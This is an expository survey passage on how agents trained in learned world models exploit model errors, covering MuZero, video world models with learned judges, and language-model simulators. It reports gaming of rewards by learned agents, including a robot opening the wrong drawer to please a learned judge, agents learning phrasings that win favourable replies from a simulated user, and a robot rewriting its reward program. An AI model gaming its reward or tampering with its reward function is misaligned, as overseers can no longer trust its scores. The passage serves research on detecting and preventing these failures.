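Some failures of imagined practice begin with the rewards rather than with hallucinated values. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), published in 2019, adds short imagined trajectories to the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that this helped on OpenAI Gym, a popular set of simulated robots. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar set, MBPO often failed to improve on a random policy. Its value estimates were much too low in some tasks and too high in others. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, MBPO did not consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic.

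The same researchers later reported a more mundane cause in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). MBPO trains one network to predict both rewards and changes in state, without putting them on the same scale. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the network learned the rewards badly and predicted almost no reward. This lowered the value estimates, because imagined steps made up 95% of the training data. The model was also less reliable because it predicted changes in state instead of the next state. Correcting both faults let MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed.

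Comparing imagined rewards with real ones can distinguish the two kinds of failure. In the experiments by Sims and colleagues, the imagined rewards matched the real ones but the value estimates exploded, whereas here the rewards were already wrong. A match still leaves more than one possible cause. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports unstable training on a humanoid task even with high-quality imagined data, and gives overfitting by the critic as a suspected cause.

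### When the model and the values agree

Dyna adjusts values to fit the model. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, also adjust the model to fit the values. On imagined steps, they reduce

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]²

where the model produces both the reward and the states. The true model and the true values make this zero. So do many false ones, including a model with no reward anywhere and values of zero everywhere.

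Making the robot's values agree with its model can correct its error, depending on what the model predicts after B. With V(A) = 0.9 and V(B) = 1, the imagined move from A to B already satisfies the equation, because 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Suppose the model also predicts that a robot inside the wall stays there without reward. Then V(B) = 1 is inconsistent with the model, and imagined updates that start from B lower it towards 0. But if the model predicts that the robot comes out on the far side and drives to the pad, V(B) = 0.9 and V(A) = 0.81 fit the model exactly. More imagined practice won't change these values, and only a real collision can show that they are wrong.

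For this reason Farquhar and colleagues always combine the new updates with training on real experience. Their results also depend on which side of the equation an update may change. Adjusting everything at once worked badly in Atari games, perhaps because the system drifted towards trivial solutions. Holding the target r + γV(s′) fixed and adjusting V(s), together with the part of the model that produced s, worked better. This version learned faster than the baseline in five of six test games and modestly improved the median score over 57 Atari games.

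They also tested what happens when one component starts out wrong. In small random problems, they added noise to the initial reward model. This hurt the self-consistent agent more than Dyna, because the bad rewards distorted its dynamics model, which then distorted the values further. When the noise was in the initial values instead, the self-consistent agent seemed to recover slightly faster, but the difference was within the margin of error. Making the components agree spreads errors as well as accurate information, so it helps when real data has made at least one component accurate.

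Farquhar and colleagues tested an Atari agent with a model that learns to predict rewards, values and actions, but whose internal states do not have to match real ones. When they applied ordinary Dyna updates to the model, changing only the values, performance fell consistently.

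## MuZero: searching a model trained only to predict reward and value

MuZero also plans with a model whose hidden states need not match anything real. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as the successor to AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero had no simulator to search with, so it learned a model from its own play. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. Before each move it compares dozens or hundreds of imagined futures, so it has many chances to choose one that its model predicts wrongly. This does little harm, seemingly in part because the search stays close to moves the agent already favours.

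### Three functions and a tree

The model consists of three functions, which MuZero learns together:

- s⁰ = h(recent observations)
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The encoder h turns the robot's recent camera images into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a predicted value and a policy prior, which gives a probability for each move. The superscript k counts imagined steps. The model has no decoder to turn hidden states back into images, so a designer cannot look at one and see that it represents something impossible, such as a robot standing inside a wall.

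The search builds a tree of hidden states, adding one per simulation:

```
s0 = h(recent observations)
repeat 50 times:                  # 800 in board games
    from s0, follow the highest-scoring move at each state
    at the first move not yet tried:
        r, s = g(state, move)
        p, v = f(s)
        add s to the tree
    average the rewards on the path, plus v, into each move on the path
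make a real move, favouring those the search tried most often
```

The score that decides which move to follow is

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × c × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average return of the simulations that went through move a, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. P(a) is the prior probability of the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N.

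Suppose the robot is on the square beside the missing wall. The prior gives 0.97 to the move towards the doorway and 0.01 to each of the other three, and the doorway move's average value stays at 0.6. An untried move has Q = 0. After 49 simulations, the move into the wall scores 0.01 × 1.25 × 7 ≈ 0.09, while the doorway move scores 0.77. Without the random noise that MuZero adds during training, the search first tries the wall after about 2,150 simulations. Even if the false route looks perfect, it needs roughly another 2,150 visits to overtake the doorway. With an even prior of 0.25 for each move, the search would try the wall within ten simulations.

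The prior also has to steer the search away from illegal moves, which AlphaZero's simulator ruled out. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root of the tree, where it can check them against the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search can try any move and can even continue after the game has ended. MuZero relies on the network learning to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

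### What the training loss checks

Each training example is a stretch of real play. MuZero encodes the observation at the start and runs the model for five steps through the moves that the agent really made. At every step it compares the model's predictions with targets from the log:

loss = sum over k = 0 to 5 of [reward error + value error + policy error]

There is also a small penalty on large weights. The reward target is the number that the reward function paid, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. The policy target is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. In Atari, the value target is

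z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

where the u's are real rewards and ν is the search's value estimate ten steps later. In board games the target is simply the final result.

Dreamer trains its policy mostly on imagined rewards. In MuZero, imagined rewards affect training only through the search, which supplies the policy target and the value estimate ν. No part of MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with the real image that followed.

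### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of why such a model might be good enough. A policy's Bellman update replaces V(s) with the average of r + γV(s′) when the agent follows that policy from s. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions V, if they produce the same updates. A model of the robot's room could therefore get the colour of the walls wrong and still be value equivalent to the real room.

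*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a looser version, which requires only that every policy in the chosen set has the same value in the model as in reality, from every state. In one test, a model of a small four-room grid met this requirement even though it let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid did not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had its true value.

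If the set contains all deterministic policies, the model ranks them all correctly, so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, and a planner choosing among them has no ranking errors to exploit. Such a model can also be easier to learn than a complete one, because a network of limited size can ignore whatever doesn't affect reward. For both reasons, a model that doesn't resemble the world could be harder to exploit than one that does.

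However, Grimm and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is missing from the set, since that policy might be the best one and the model could give it any value. They also show that a simplified form of MuZero's loss controls the error for a single policy, the one the agent is currently following. Suppose the robot always goes round by the doorway. A model that predicts 0.39 for this route and 0.73 for driving through the wall is equivalent to the real environment for the robot's policy, but the planner will choose to drive through the wall. Training on images at least encourages a model to represent the wall as the robot drives past, although the model may still predict a clear path through it.

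As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored some of the agent's past policies with their approximate values and trained the model to be accurate for those policies too. This gave a small but significant improvement across the 57 Atari games. The remedy still covers only policies the agent has already followed, while a search is useful because it can find new ones.

### How far the accuracy extends

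He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's model is for other policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, using deterministic versions of all three tasks. They ran the same sequences of moves in each agent's model and in the real task, and took the absolute difference between the two discounted sums of reward.

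For an agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with the horizon, even within the range that training covered (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent for the policy that had produced their data.

The researchers next tested every possible sequence of eight moves in Cart Pole and of four moves in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to make. This held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

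They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. If those errors are underestimates, a longer search won't discover the better policy, because the model doesn't assign it a high value.

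### Search without the prior

He and colleagues then let the agents plan with and without the policy prior. To isolate the model's contribution, they estimated the value of each new state in the search by playing random moves in the model instead of using the value network. In what they call free search, they replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all moves.

Free search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent after enough training, but much less well than free search with the true dynamics. When the prior was restored, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, planning in the learned model never beat the policy network.

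The prior helps partly by directing the search to good moves, which saves time and would help with a perfect model too. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt planning with the learned model more than planning with the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. He and colleagues infer that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They checked this directly in Cart Pole, where, after 2,000 training steps, value errors were smaller along trajectories simulated with the prior than along those simulated without it. For the other two tasks, they rely on the link between familiar moves and small errors. In Breakout, removing the prior hurt planning with the learned model no more than planning with the true one, so the search's failure there without the prior is weaker evidence about the model.

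These results are consistent with model exploitation but do not establish it. An absolute error of 5 can mean that the model predicted 5 points too many or 5 too few, and only an overestimate makes a planner favour a sequence. If the errors go both ways, the optimiser's curse implies that free search will select the overestimates. But free search would also fail if the model predicted much the same reward for every unfamiliar sequence, because it would then play almost at random. Comparing predicted with real returns, as Spieler and Behnke did for a Dreamer agent, would distinguish these explanations, since under exploitation the predicted returns should exceed the real ones by a large margin that grows with the number of simulations. The study does not report this comparison.

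These planning tests also used a weaker version of MuZero than the real one. With its value network in place, MuZero played much better than its policy network alone in all three tasks. He et al. speculate that the model may contribute more by helping the networks represent values and policies than by finding new plans.

### Averaging errors and selecting them

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues conclude more favourably that planning itself corrects many of the model's errors. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states into images. In the board games, the decoded images stayed clear for several imagined steps but were blurred by the twentieth. In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded images even when the agent had just encoded the state from the real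 screen.

The decoder also revealed impossible states in the search. One Gomoku tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and a position in which White completed a row after Black had already won. The images of these states were blurred, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of a game.

Guei and colleagues studied how errors combine by comparing the network's values for imagined states with its values for the corresponding real ones. In Go, the two values for a single state differed more as the imagined sequence got longer, but their averages over 15 or 30 successive states were much closer because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off. In Pong, averaging made hardly any difference, apparently because the estimates were consistently too high or too low.

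Averaging helps a tree search, because Q(a) is an average over many simulations. Suppose a move is worth 0.5 and four simulations estimate it at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is exactly right, whereas a planner that took the highest estimate would be off by 0.4. But MuZero then favours moves with high averages, and averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole branch. Guei and colleagues measured how errors cancelled along games the agents had actually played, where no search had picked out states for their high imagined value. They also compared against the network's own estimates, so their measurement would miss an error that affected the real and imagined states equally.

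Playing strength gives a more direct test. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The original MuZero showed a milder contrast. In Go, it matched a search that used the true rules, even with a hundred times its usual search time. In Atari, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, and much longer searches did slightly worse. Larger searches can do worse because they reach deeper states, where errors have built up, or because they try more of the moves that the prior would otherwise exclude, but these experiments don't separate these two explanations.

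### How much depends on the search

False plans do less harm to an agent that hardly needs its search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full algorithm. When the search does not set the learning targets, the agent computes them by looking only one step ahead.

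| Search sets learning targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training. When the researchers tested finished agents on every task except Go, search added a median of 7.4 percentage points to the score of the policy network alone. Extending the search to 625 simulations lowered the score by 4.7 points compared with using the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the score by only about 2 points. Searching during testing did matter a lot in Go and Acrobot.

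A false plan found during testing can therefore do only limited damage on most of these tasks, and the designer could turn the search off with little loss of performance. A false plan matters more during training, because the policy is trained to match the search's choices. If the search repeatedly favours the wall, the prior learns to favour it too and stops steering the search away from it.

Hamrick and colleagues also found that the prior protects against more than errors in the model. When they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of its prior, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, an agent with five simulations tries each of the five possible moves once, then takes the one with the highest estimated value. It did far worse than the policy network alone. Because the simulator's dynamics were exact, the fault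 had to lie in the value estimates, which the researchers suggest are least accurate after moves the agent rarely makes. Sims and colleagues later found the same problem in offline learning, where perfect models also led agents to overrated states.

### How real play exposes a false plan

As with Dreamer, acting on a false plan produces the data that corrects it. If the search sends the robot into the wall, the next round of training pushes the model to predict a reward of 0 along that sequence of moves.

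MuZero also has no equivalent of the imagined updates that kept raising the value of the square beside the wall in Dyna-style training. The closest thing is ν, the search's value estimate, which is used in the value target. With Atari's discount factor of 0.997, γ¹⁰ is 0.97, so after ten bumps without reward the target is still 0.97ν. If the search kept overrating the square, its learned value would fall slowly. Correcting the model's reward predictions speeds this up because it also lowers ν. In board games, the target is the final result, so a lost game directly corrects the values of all its positions.

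When training on Atari, MuZero samples logged steps in proportion to |ν − z|, the gap between the search's value estimate and the observed return, so steps where the estimate was badly wrong come up more often. It scales down the updates from these steps to compensate, which keeps the average update to the network the same.

Real play still doesn't correct errors about moves the agent never makes, such as the overestimated value of the state the planner avoids in Lin and colleagues' example. They argue that occasional random moves won't reliably fix this in TD-MPC2, because value errors accumulate during training and widen the gap between what the planner does and what the policy network would do.

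A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches again from old positions with the latest network and uses the results as policy targets in 80% of its updates. This makes better use of each game, but searching again doesn't show what would actually have happened after moves that were never played.

### Losses and successors since 2025

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, and its designers left random environments to later work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists work on random environments among several lines of successors, along with offline learning and more complex sets of actions. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a random model with MuZero's loss can give wrong answers.

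Suppose a move on a slippery floor leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth 0. A correct random model draws one of these outcomes, and the loss compares its value with that of an independently drawn real outcome. The two values differ half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has the same average value but an average squared error of only 0.25, so minimizing the loss favors it over the correct model. Even if the model is perfect, the loss also pulls the value estimates for both states towards 0.5, because it compares the value of one outcome with the return from another. A planner would then rate both states equally.

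Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing several imagined outcomes and subtracting their variance, and they train values with an ordinary update on each state separately. They prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the right average value one step ahead in a stochastic environment, which supports MuZero's original design. On simulated humanoids, the correction clearly helped agents that used a MuZero-style loss. On simulated dogs, the correction mattered less, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones, even though the simulator was deterministic. The researchers suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors, much as a higher temperature did in the Doom experiment. They did not measure exploitation directly, and on the humanoids a deterministic model did best overall.

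Agents in the TD-MPC family use a similar loss for robot control, but they also train each predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the next real observation. This constrains the predicted states somewhat more than MuZero does, but it does not guarantee accurate values, as the large overestimates in TD-MPC2 showed. Several successors train the policy network to stay close to the planner's choices. One of them, BMPC, trains it to imitate the planner, and Spieler and Behnke found that BMPC overestimated its returns only slightly on a running-dog task.

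Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, also change how the planner scores imagined futures. Their agent, PL-MPC, has several value networks and, when these disagree, subtracts a penalty from the value at the end of a trajectory. It also uses more real rewards in its value targets, and imitates the planner's moves most strongly in episodes that actually went well. It raised its predecessor's average return from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, with wide variation between training runs. On a running task, the return fell from 852 to 658. The agent combines three changes, so these scores do not isolate the penalty's effect. The penalty also cannot detect an overestimate that all the value networks share.

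## Robots and language agents trained in large generative models

Most of the agents described so far learned a model of one game or simulated robot. Since 2025, many researchers have instead adapted a large pretrained video generator or language model to predict what follows from an agent's actions, and used it as the agent's practice environment. A video generator doesn't produce rewards, so a second learned model usually determines whether an imagined attempt succeeded. A false success can therefore come from an inaccurate video or from an error in assessing an accurate one.

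### Practising inside a video

The robots in these studies run vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations. Trial and error can improve them further, but on a real robot it is slow and risky, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. In a video model, only the starting image has to be real:

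```
repeat:
    start from a real camera image
    for each of 8 attempts:
        until the attempt ends:
            actions = policy(latest images, instruction)
            images = video_model(recent images, actions)
        reward = 1 if the judge finds success in the images, else 0
    make the actions of above-average attempts more likely
```

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that the video model takes about six seconds to generate 24 frames and that training on one task takes 25 to 35 hours.

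The last line of the loop usually uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is a false success and the rest fail, the false success gets a weight of about 2.5 and each failure gets −0.35. If four of the eight are false successes, each gets only 0.94, so each false success changes the policy more when false successes are rare. If all eight are false successes, the policy learns nothing from them, much like the Doom controllers whose monsters never fired. GRPO has no value function, so it can't produce the hallucinated values found in Dyna-style agents, and any false reward has to come from the images or the judge.

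### Who decides that the robot succeeded

The judges vary. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a small image classifier that gives a reward of 1 when it estimates the probability of success at 0.5 or more. They also tried a vision-language model that rates progress from 0 to 10. It sped up early learning, but the final policies were about equally good and generating attempts took three times as long. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o whether the robot completed the task.

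Liu and colleagues build the judge into the video model as a small network that reads the model's internal state. On eight tasks, its verdict matched the real outcome in 76% to 94% of test attempts. On three test sets, they also had Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, judge the generated frames. It was right 84%, 58% and 84% of the time, compared with 88%, 90% and 94% for the built-in judge.

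However, a more accurate judge does not fix errors in the video. If the video shows a cup standing on a plate when the real cup would have slipped, an accurate judge will still reward the attempt. A judge that reads the video model's state may be especially likely to repeat that model's mistakes.

Despite these weaknesses, practice in video models has improved real robots. The table gives success rates on physical robots before and after practice, and includes two further systems. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for imagined attempts that look unreliable. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the packing of a phone into four stages and lets the policy practise each from its own starting point, so errors have less time to build up.

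| Study and task | After imitation only | After practice in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Franka arm | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Piper arm | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, placing a cup | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, pushing a cube | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues, average of four tasks | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, two tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% |
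| Zhou and colleagues, packing a phone | 30% | 75% |

Some of these samples are small. In the cube task, for example, successes rose from 8 in 30 trials to 16. Sharma and colleagues also trained a policy in a conventional physics simulator that included replicas of the test scenes. On the real robot, practice in the video model gave better results on three of the four tasks, and practice in the simulator gave better results on the fourth, closing a drawer.

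As with Dreamer, scores in the real environment don't show how much of the imagined success was false. Sharma and colleagues warn that judges can hallucinate and that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics". They tested some of their improvements, such as adding distracting objects to the training images, only inside the video model. An error in that model that distorted the policy's training could also inflate its score in such a test.

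### Successes that happen only in the video

Video models are especially prone to errors on near misses. Liu and colleagues found that Cosmos-Predict 2, the video model they started from, often showed a successful grasp when the recorded gripper had narrowly missed the object. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples of failed grasps. When the researchers left near misses out of the training data, the generated outcome matched the real one in only 54% to 66% of cases, compared with 90% to 92% when near misses were included. *ProWorld* (2026) also reports that training on simulated failures reduced false predictions of success.

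*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the resulting bias on three two-armed tasks. Several video models predicted the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four policies, and people judged the videos, so errors by a learned judge played no part. For the baseline models, the line that best fitted the results was

success rate in the video = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

By this formula, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed 91% of the time. The overestimate is largest for weak policies because they fail more grasps, which the video can wrongly show as successes. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall bias.

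According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers often compare imagined and real success rates by their correlation across policies. This correlation can be high even when the imagined rates are inflated. For example, a video model that added nine percentage points to every policy's real success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

The action sequences in the DreamTrue test came from policies that had not trained in the models under test. Optimising a policy inside a model can widen the gap. In the *WoVR* training curves, success inside the video model could keep rising while success in the target environment (LIBERO, itself a physics simulator) lagged behind. The researchers then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and retrained the video model on them, after which the two curves agreed better. The curves alone don't show whether the video or the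 judge was at fault, but the improvement after retraining suggests that much of the problem was the video model's lack of data on the new policy's behaviour.

A further comparison on two sets of LIBERO tasks supports this. Policies reached 75.8% success with a video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised success to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

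Liu and colleagues trained a robot to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of practice, the policy sometimes moved in front of the cube instead of pushing it, because the video model predicted the results of that movement inaccurately. The researchers call this reward hacking, but it is model exploitation in the sense used here, because the false reward came only from the inaccurate video. They added recordings of the new policy's attempts to the data, retrained the video model and started again from the original policy. The resulting policy pushed more precisely and succeeded 53.3% of the time, up from 40.0% after the first round. Even the first-round policy did better than the one trained only by imitation. The researchers don't report how often the exploit occurred.

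Chen and colleagues' penalty is meant to make such false successes less rewarding. A separate network predicts a hallucination score H between 0 and 1 for each stretch of video, and the reward is multiplied by (1 − αH), where α sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns from comparisons between generated and recorded video, using image similarity, depth, motion and picture quality. On three sets of LIBERO tasks, average success was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never retrained its video model. The best α varied from 0.3 to 1 between task sets. Because H averages general quality measures, it may be low for a sharp, smooth video in which only the grasp is false.

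### A judge that rewards the wrong drawer

Even if the video is perfect, the judge can still be wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on its own by training a robot in a physics simulator, where they could check what it had really done. The robot had to open the middle drawer. The judge, a learned reward model called Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt.

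Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers rewarded true completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, within the margin of error. A second judge, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect to Robometer. The problem also occurred on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion.

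A designer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The usual test of the judge, Robometer, would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and 50% is chance). But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher 54% of the time.

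Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. At the optimum, each kind of attempt has a frequency proportional to

initial frequency × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. The judge scores the first two kinds at 0.8 and the last at 0.2. With β = 1, training raises successes to 25% and wrong-drawer failures to 20%. Both grow at the expense of the attempts that achieve little. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only has to score the wrong drawer above the average of the attempts it can replace.

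The researchers tested this explanation on a task of stacking coloured cubes. Before training, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not rise in the other two. In a video model, the two kinds of error can add up, because the policy can gain from any attempt that either the video or the judge makes look better than it is.

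### Warning signs of a wrong prediction

If false successes start as wrong predictions, it would help to know where a video model is likely to go wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026) investigated this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with the actions and rewards, and trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 of the tasks. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

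- **Misread scenes.** The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a similar one from training. An image of a new maze may come back with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze.
- **Ignored actions.** The predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on what the agent does. The test is to swap actions between examples and see whether the prediction gets worse.
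- **Impossible events.** Over several steps, the model predicts something that can't happen, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

A policy can exploit some of these model errors more than others. It has nothing to exploit in a model that ignores actions entirely, but a misread wall or an impossible event can make one route look better than another, as the missing wall did for the grid robot.

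Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, none of which requires labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction still changes during the later steps of its generation. The third compares predictions generated from different random seeds. Since busy scenes raise all three, Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task. Across 9,000 held-out clips, each signal correlated at about 0.8 with the model's loss of accuracy.

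That correlation connects the signals to errors, but the paper's main claim is that errors come from gaps in the data, and the direct evidence for this is more mixed. Distance from the nearest training examples identified ignored actions with an AUROC of 0.81 and predictions that had drifted off course with an AUROC of 0.73. The number of training frames for a task did little better than chance, at 0.60 and 0.53. The data's coverage therefore seems to matter more than its quantity. Further training that sampled every task equally often, instead of every frame, also supports the claim, because it made predictions more accurate and more responsive to actions.

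The warning signals did better than distance, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94. But for drift, the amount of motion in the scene did about as well on its own, at 0.93. This may be because, under the paper's definition, a prediction is drifting if it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame, and repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves.

The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang used a planner to find actions that the first signal marked as likely to cause hallucinations, then carried out those actions in the real task and added the results to the training data. They did this for ten tasks the model had never seen, with 50 real trajectories per task, and then measured how well a planner performed using the model.

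| Extra data for each new task | Planner's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 trajectories of doing nothing | 0.163 |
| 50 trajectories of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 trajectories chosen by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| 50 trajectories by an expert policy or by people | 0.362 |

An agent acting at random without a model scored 0.118. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but uninformative data seems to have made the model worse for planning.

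The study measures prediction failures that a planner could exploit. It does not measure exploitation itself, since Hansen and Wang did not compare predicted with real rewards. However, their data collection shows that a planner can steer towards situations the model predicts badly when the planner's objective favours them. A planner that maximises predicted reward would steer only towards those where the model predicts high reward.

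### Language models as practice worlds

Language agents act by writing text or calling software tools, so a language model can simulate their surroundings. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), a model reasons step by step about the result of an agent's action and writes out the next state. Agents trained on this synthetic experience improved, including those that went on to real environments. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests such simulators against programs that compute the correct result. It gives the simulator the current state and the rules for the action, so errors can't come from losing track of earlier steps.

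Agents can also exploit simulated people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained with a language model playing the user, who gives instructions and answers questions. When the simulated user ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly predictable, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0, but its performance on the real task got worse. The paper concludes that the agent had learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that particular model. The pattern resembles the Doom experiment at low temperature, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the agent learned a trick or just overfitted to a user who always talks the same way.

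Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, use a language model for looking ahead instead of for practice. They trained it to predict the next text description of a household, a science laboratory or an online shop, using expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. Before each real action, the agent

1. decides how many steps to look ahead, which can be none;
2. proposes actions while the world model writes what would follow;
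3. reviews the imagined trajectory for progress and problems, then chooses a real action.

One variant, which keeps the agent's own network fixed, completed 35.7% of household tasks with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, compared with 17.1% for a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting. The world model was trained on expert demonstrations that the standard method did not use, which may explain part of the gain. In the other variant, the agent also uses reinforcement learning to learn when to look ahead. This variant completed 85.1% of the tasks, compared with 67.9% for imitation alone and 82.8% for the best earlier method.

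The second variant learns from the reward

r = r_env − λ_K K − λ_step

where r_env is the reward from the actual task environment, K is the number of imagined steps, and the λ's are small costs. An imagined success adds nothing to this reward, and imagining it costs λ_K per step. This is the reverse of Thinker's planning bonus, so the agent can't profit from pleasant daydreams. It also reviews a single imagined trajectory before each action instead of picking the best of thousands, which gives the optimiser's curse little to work on. A false prediction can still persuade it to take a bad action. During reinforcement training, the missing reward then makes that choice less likely, but in the variant with a fixed network the same mistake can recur on every task.

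## Which reward function scores an imagined future

When an agent correctly predicts the results of tampering with its reward function, its choice depends on which function scores the prediction. For the robot that can rewrite its reward program, the plan to do so scores 7.29 under the new program and 0 under the current one.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this choice with causal influence diagrams, which have a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward the agent maximises and a circle for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. Tampering can be a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision, through the reward function, to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't show that one exists. For example, if the reward function already gave the highest possible reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by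 tampering, even with such a chain in the diagram.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

In their main example, an agent pushes objects around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

observed reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

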